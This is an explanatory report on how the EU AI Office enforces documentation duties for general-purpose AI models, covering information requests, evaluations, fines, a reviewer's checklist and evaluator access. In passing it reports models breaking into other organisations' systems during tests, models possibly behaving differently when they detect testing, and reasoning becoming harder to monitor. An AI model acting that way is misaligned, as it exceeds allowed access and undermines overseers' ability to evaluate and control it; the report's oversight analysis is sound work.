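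A safety assessor needs to know whether the same failure could spread to many products. Sol tends to reproduce vulnerable code, so different customers may receive the same flaw. The secure-coding score can't measure how strongly the flaws are linked, so the assessor should check this directly by giving similar requests to many copies of the model and comparing the vulnerabilities.

The published results give little reason to think the risk in legal summaries is specific to the most advanced models. GPT-5's combined score was only about one point higher than GPT-4.1's, and strong and weak models alike made omissions. The study didn't measure whether lawyers check a newer model's summaries less often.

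The AI Office could use the records to check whether a provider has described its model honestly. If a provider advertises its model for secure software development but tested it only on short functions, the Office could ask for results from larger projects. It could also ask why an entry on legal work omits how often the model invents rulings.

Neither record is enough to determine whether a model has high-impact capabilities. The best secure-coding score on LSCBench was only 25%, but a low score does not rule out such capabilities, because Article 3(64) compares models with one another rather than with a standard of good software. The top scores are also too close to separate the leading models. Wang and colleagues improved a relatively small model's secure coding with targeted training, so a high score could reflect specialisation more than general strength.

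Legal summarising is an even weaker basis for classification. GPT-5 scored below the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash on the checklist, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored below Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 may have scored lower partly because it often produced lists instead of the requested narrative, which affected its style score and perhaps its choice of details. A regulator that relied on this test could mistake a difference in writing style for a difference in capability.

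## How the AI Office checks the documents, and where they fall short

The AI Office usually begins with an informal discussion. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these "technical compliance dialogues" as the first tool of choice. The Office uses its formal powers only when a dialogue is not enough.

| Formal step | When the Commission can take it | What it can require |
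|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | To assess compliance, or when the scientific panel needs information for its work | Existing documents and any further information necessary |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | When that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at Union level | Access to the model |
| Measures (Article 93) | Where necessary and appropriate | Compliance, safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
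| Fine (Article 101) | After an intentional or negligent breach | Up to EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### From a request to a fine

Under Article 91, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. The European Commission's *Article 91* page adds that a lawyer may answer for the provider, but the provider remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

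Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, says the first requests were titled "Simple request for information". That title could mislead a provider because, according to Mondaq, replying to a "simple" request is voluntary for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Providers of general-purpose models, however, "shall supply" the information under Article 91, and the Commission can fine them if they don't.

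If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the Board, which represents the member states. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel, without showing that the answers were insufficient. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model through APIs or to its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page.

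Article 93 lets the Commission request measures from providers, but it treats the two layers of duties differently. Point (a), as given on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, covers measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, on documentation and authorised representatives, but doesn't mention Article 55. Under point (b), the Commission can require safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Point (c), on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, has no such condition, although proportionality would still limit its use. A provider can avoid a dispute by offering safeguards during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can then make that offer binding.

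A fine doesn't require all the earlier steps. The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists four grounds for one: infringing the Act, failing to answer a request properly, failing to take a requested measure, and failing to give access for an evaluation. The 3% limit is the higher of the two limits for any company with a turnover above EUR 500 million. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

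The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets out the procedure. The provider has at least 21 days to reply to the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement (one that holds on first examination) and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers.

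The Commission has five years to impose a fine, starting when the conduct ends. An information request restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding any time the case spends before the Court. If a provider corrects a misleading document on 1 March 2027, the Commission could fine it until 1 March 2032, or as late as 1 March 2037 if it sent requests in the meantime. If the model came out in 2026, the Code's ten-year period for keeping old documentation would end before the 2037 date, so a provider that discards its records as soon as the Code allows might no longer have the evidence to defend itself.

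### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office very probably sent its first requests on 24 August, the date Mätzler gives. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed requests to more than 30 companies. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Executive Vice-President Virkkunen told the outlet the Commission had first used its powers that week, which began on Monday 24 August. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) mentions a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen that weekend, which may explain the date of 29 August.

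According to Mondaq, the first of two sets of requests covered the safety and security of models, protection against physical, human and AI-related threats, independent external evaluations, and how providers monitor models after release. The second set went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in the informal dialogues. They had to supply the summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules.

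Mondaq reports more than 30 copyright requests alone, but that is probably the total for both sets. Virkkunen later said that about 10 companies had received requests about safety and about 20 about copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients. The Commission also sent guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation, because the most advanced models have become so hard to assess.

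The requests came after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. In September, a Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission was also building its own secure test environments so it would not have to rely only on providers' reports.

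Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was reviewing the replies by 11 October. A request doesn't mean a company has broken the law, and some of the companies may still have had time to comply, because the deadline for older models is August 2027. By early December, there was no public report of a formal evaluation, a corrective measure or a fine, and the companies' replies remained confidential.

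In October, Virkkunen said that companies' warnings about extremely dangerous AI might be partly marketing, but that a company should not sell a system it considers very dangerous (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). Her second point is sensible, but it could discourage frank reporting. If the AI Office reacts more strongly to a provider that describes a danger than to one that never tested for it, providers will have a reason to test less.

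The Office has few people for this work. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that it has 145 staff, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. That is about four safety specialists for each of the roughly 10 companies in the first set of requests. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for early enforcement, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. She expects the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years.

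### What studies of public documents found

Signatories send their Model Reports to the AI Office, so outside researchers mostly have to judge what companies publish. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, includes a comparison of 39 models from 13 providers by how openly their developers document them. Four of the providers (Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI) had signed the Code and accounted for 18 of the models. On the study's own scale, signatories averaged 27.6 and the others 26.3, but the results varied by subject:

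| Subject | Signatories | Non-signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Use and deployment | 63.0% | 46.8% |
| Distribution and access | 76.8% | 84.9% |
| Architecture and properties | 93.5% | 100% |
| Training and data | 45.1% | 51.2% |
| Compute and energy | 5.6% | 16.7% |

The researchers think non-signatories did better on four of the five subjects because more of their models are open-weight, and publishing a model's weights involves documenting its architecture and how to obtain it. The comparison also includes only four signatories, so one company's habits could change the averages considerably.

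These figures show that signing the Code has not made this information public. Compute and energy was the weakest subject for both groups. The figures are not evidence that the signatories are breaking the Code, because it lets them give the training compute to the AI Office without publishing it.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) scores the summaries that every provider must publish. The summary for SmolLM, a small open model, scored 89% for completeness but 77% for correctness. Its section on public datasets was nearly perfect, but the section on synthetic and other data scored 42% for correctness and zero for comprehension and usefulness. Across five of the summaries, the correctness of the general information ranged from 54% to 100%. A provider can therefore fill in most of the template and still give readers wrong information. Mistakes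 about synthetic data can also affect the compute count.

Other work mainly offers ways to score documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates frameworks on each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (exemplary), using criteria similar to some of the Code's provisions. A score of 50% means the framework has a structured approach but important gaps. The scale has smaller steps near the bottom so that reviewers can distinguish a passing mention from no mention. The scores are useful for comparing what companies promise, but a reviewer who has only the framework can't check whether the company keeps those promises.

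*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) divides model documentation into 8 sections and 23 subsections and gives most weight to safety. Safety evaluation counts for 25% of the score, critical risks for 20% and risk mitigations for 4%. The paper draws on Annex IV of the Act, which concerns high-risk systems, so a high score is not evidence of compliance with Annex XI. The total can also hide a serious omission, since a provider that wrote nothing about critical risks or mitigations could still score 76%.

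*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work on evaluation reports and identifies three recurring problems. Readers often can't repeat a test (reproducibility), find or understand its results (accessibility), or tell who is responsible for them (accountability). The paper proposes a short standard summary for each evaluation, which would make results easier to find and understand. But a short summary can't contain everything another laboratory needs to repeat a complicated test, so it should link to the full methods.

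None of these studies measures how often companies leave out elicitation details or baselines, although the ARC-AGI-3 results show how much such details can matter.

### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer at the AI Office, or at a company that builds on the model, can use the following questions. An overall score is less useful because one missing fact may invalidate a whole safety claim.

| Fault | Sign that reveals it | Question to ask |
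|---|---|---|
| Claim too broad | One score for "coding" or "legal work" | Which tasks did you test, and how did the results differ? |
| Wrong version | The test is older than the latest training or tools | What has changed since the test? |
| Missing elicitation detail | No harness, computing budget or number of attempts | Was the score still rising when you stopped? |
| Safeguards hide an ability | Many refusals in a test of a dangerous skill | What was the result with safeguards off? |
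| Broken runs count as failures | The model does much worse than its predecessor on one test | How many runs ended early, and who read them? |
| Unclear scoring | No rule for cheating or refusals | What is the score under each way of counting them? |
| Missing baseline | "Improved" or "expert-level" with no comparison | Who or what else did the same tasks, with which tools? |
| False precision | A percentage without a number of tasks | How many independent tasks were there, and what is the interval? |
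| Unsupported "cannot" | No successes in a few attempts | What success rate could the test have missed? |
| Filled in but wrong | Totals or sources that don't match other documents | Which records support this entry? |
| Late document | A date after the release | What did the people who approved the release have in front of them? |
| Shallow outside test | An evaluator's name, but no account of access or time | What did the evaluator request and not receive? |

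Suppose a provider claims in its Model Report that its model cannot take control of a power grid's equipment, because it failed in all 20 test runs. At 95% confidence, 20 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 14%. The reviewer asks who read the runs and learns that 12 of them ended early because the model ran out of tokens. The eight remaining attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 31%. If the provider's risk tier starts at a 10% success rate, the test could not have supported the claim even if all 20 runs had been completed.

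The reviewer should start with faults that could change a decision, such as whether a model reaches a risk tier or belongs in the systemic-risk class. A missing interval around a result far below the tier can wait. If the provider supplies the original records, the reviewer may be able to correct the conclusion without further testing. If the records don't exist or don't settle the question, the AI Office has good grounds for an evaluation under Article 92.

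### Giving outside evaluators deep access

Some faults, such as the hidden misbehaviour that METR worries about, don't show up in even the best document. Evaluators would need deep access to detect that misbehaviour.

The Commission's implementing regulation lets it demand access to a model's weights, source code and the infrastructure that runs it for an evaluation. Evaluators may also inspect and change the model's internal state while they use it. They can have as much access as the provider's own employees, and the provider must not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can have logging switched off where necessary, so that the provider can't watch the tests.

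This approach creates a security risk because every additional copy of the weights is another target for thieves. It therefore seems better for evaluators to work on the provider's machines or in the Commission's secure test environments. But the provider can observe the tests more easily on its own machines. Switching off the provider's logs would solve that problem but make it harder to detect an evaluator who misused the access. An independent log that only the Commission can read would be a reasonable compromise.

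Finding suitable experts is also difficult. Before appointing one, the European Commission must consider any ownership, management or staff the expert shares with a provider, and any contracts with providers during at least the previous 12 months. A contract doesn't automatically exclude the expert. A stricter rule might exclude many of the people who know these models best, since much of their experience comes from working with developers. The Commission can choose experts from its scientific panel, from a standing list or through an ordinary procurement procedure. Providers can object to an expert, but the Commission doesn't have to end the appointment.

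If teams of three spent the Code's 20 business days on each of the four specified risks, for just one model from each of 10 providers, this would take roughly 2,400 person-days, or about 11 people working for a year. That is more than a quarter of the AI Office's current safety staff.

Access is less reliable when it depends on a company's goodwill. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic did not give the UK's AISI access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. Days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. A provider that refuses the Commission access under Article 92 risks a fine, but the Commission needs a specific reason for each evaluation. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies. These teams could notice problems during training, well before a Model Report exists, but they might become less critical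 of people they worked beside every day.

The AI Office should therefore reserve deep access for safety cases that depend on claims the provider's documents cannot prove, such as the claim that a model behaves the same way whether or not it detects that it is being tested. An outside team with ordinary access can check most benchmark scores.

### Making providers disclose their choices

Martino Lena proposed a less demanding remedy in November 2026. She argues that providers make many value judgements that look like technical decisions, including what counts as safe, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. The Code requires providers to give reasons for some of these choices, but lets them decide how much explanation is enough.

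Under her proposal, the AI Office would maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life at which such choices arise. It could follow the stages already in the Code, from identifying risks to monitoring a released model. Providers would record what they chose at each point and the principles they applied. The Office could then compare providers, notice outliers and challenge their reasons, but it would not prescribe what to choose.

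One of her examples is OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra after the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI treated the model's alignment as the main safeguard and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. Better measurements could show how much harder monitoring had become, but someone still had to decide how much difficulty was acceptable. The proposal would make that decision easier to find and contest.

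A record of why testing stopped could be just as useful. A provider might have stopped because more computing time no longer improved the score, because the budget ran out or because the release date had arrived. The first reason supports a claim about the model's limits much better than the other two. A reader of an ordinary report may learn only that testing lasted 20 days, not why it stopped.

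The disclosures would be far less burdensome than deep access, but they would still have drawbacks. Staff would have to record decisions as they made them, since explanations written months later tend to make a choice look more deliberate than it was. Lawyers might reduce every answer to the same safe phrases. If the list covered every judgement in a model's development, the important ones would be hard to find. Some answers could also help attackers, for example by revealing which dangerous skills a provider had stopped testing early, so the Office would need to keep parts of them confidential.

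The list should therefore cover only choices that could change a conclusion, and providers should give the result under the main alternative where they can. In the earlier example, the way of counting refusals changed a model's score from 40% to 60%. That choice determines whether the provider needs further safeguards if the risk tier starts at 50%, but a footnote is enough if the tier starts at 80%.

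Martino Lena would add the taxonomy to the next revision of the Code, but the AI Office could start sooner. Article 91 already allows it to request any additional information it needs to assess compliance, which would often include a provider's reason for stopping a dangerous-capability test. A common list would still be better for comparing companies, and it would help evaluators decide where to look first. Only an evaluator with access to the provider's records could find out whether the stated reasons were true.
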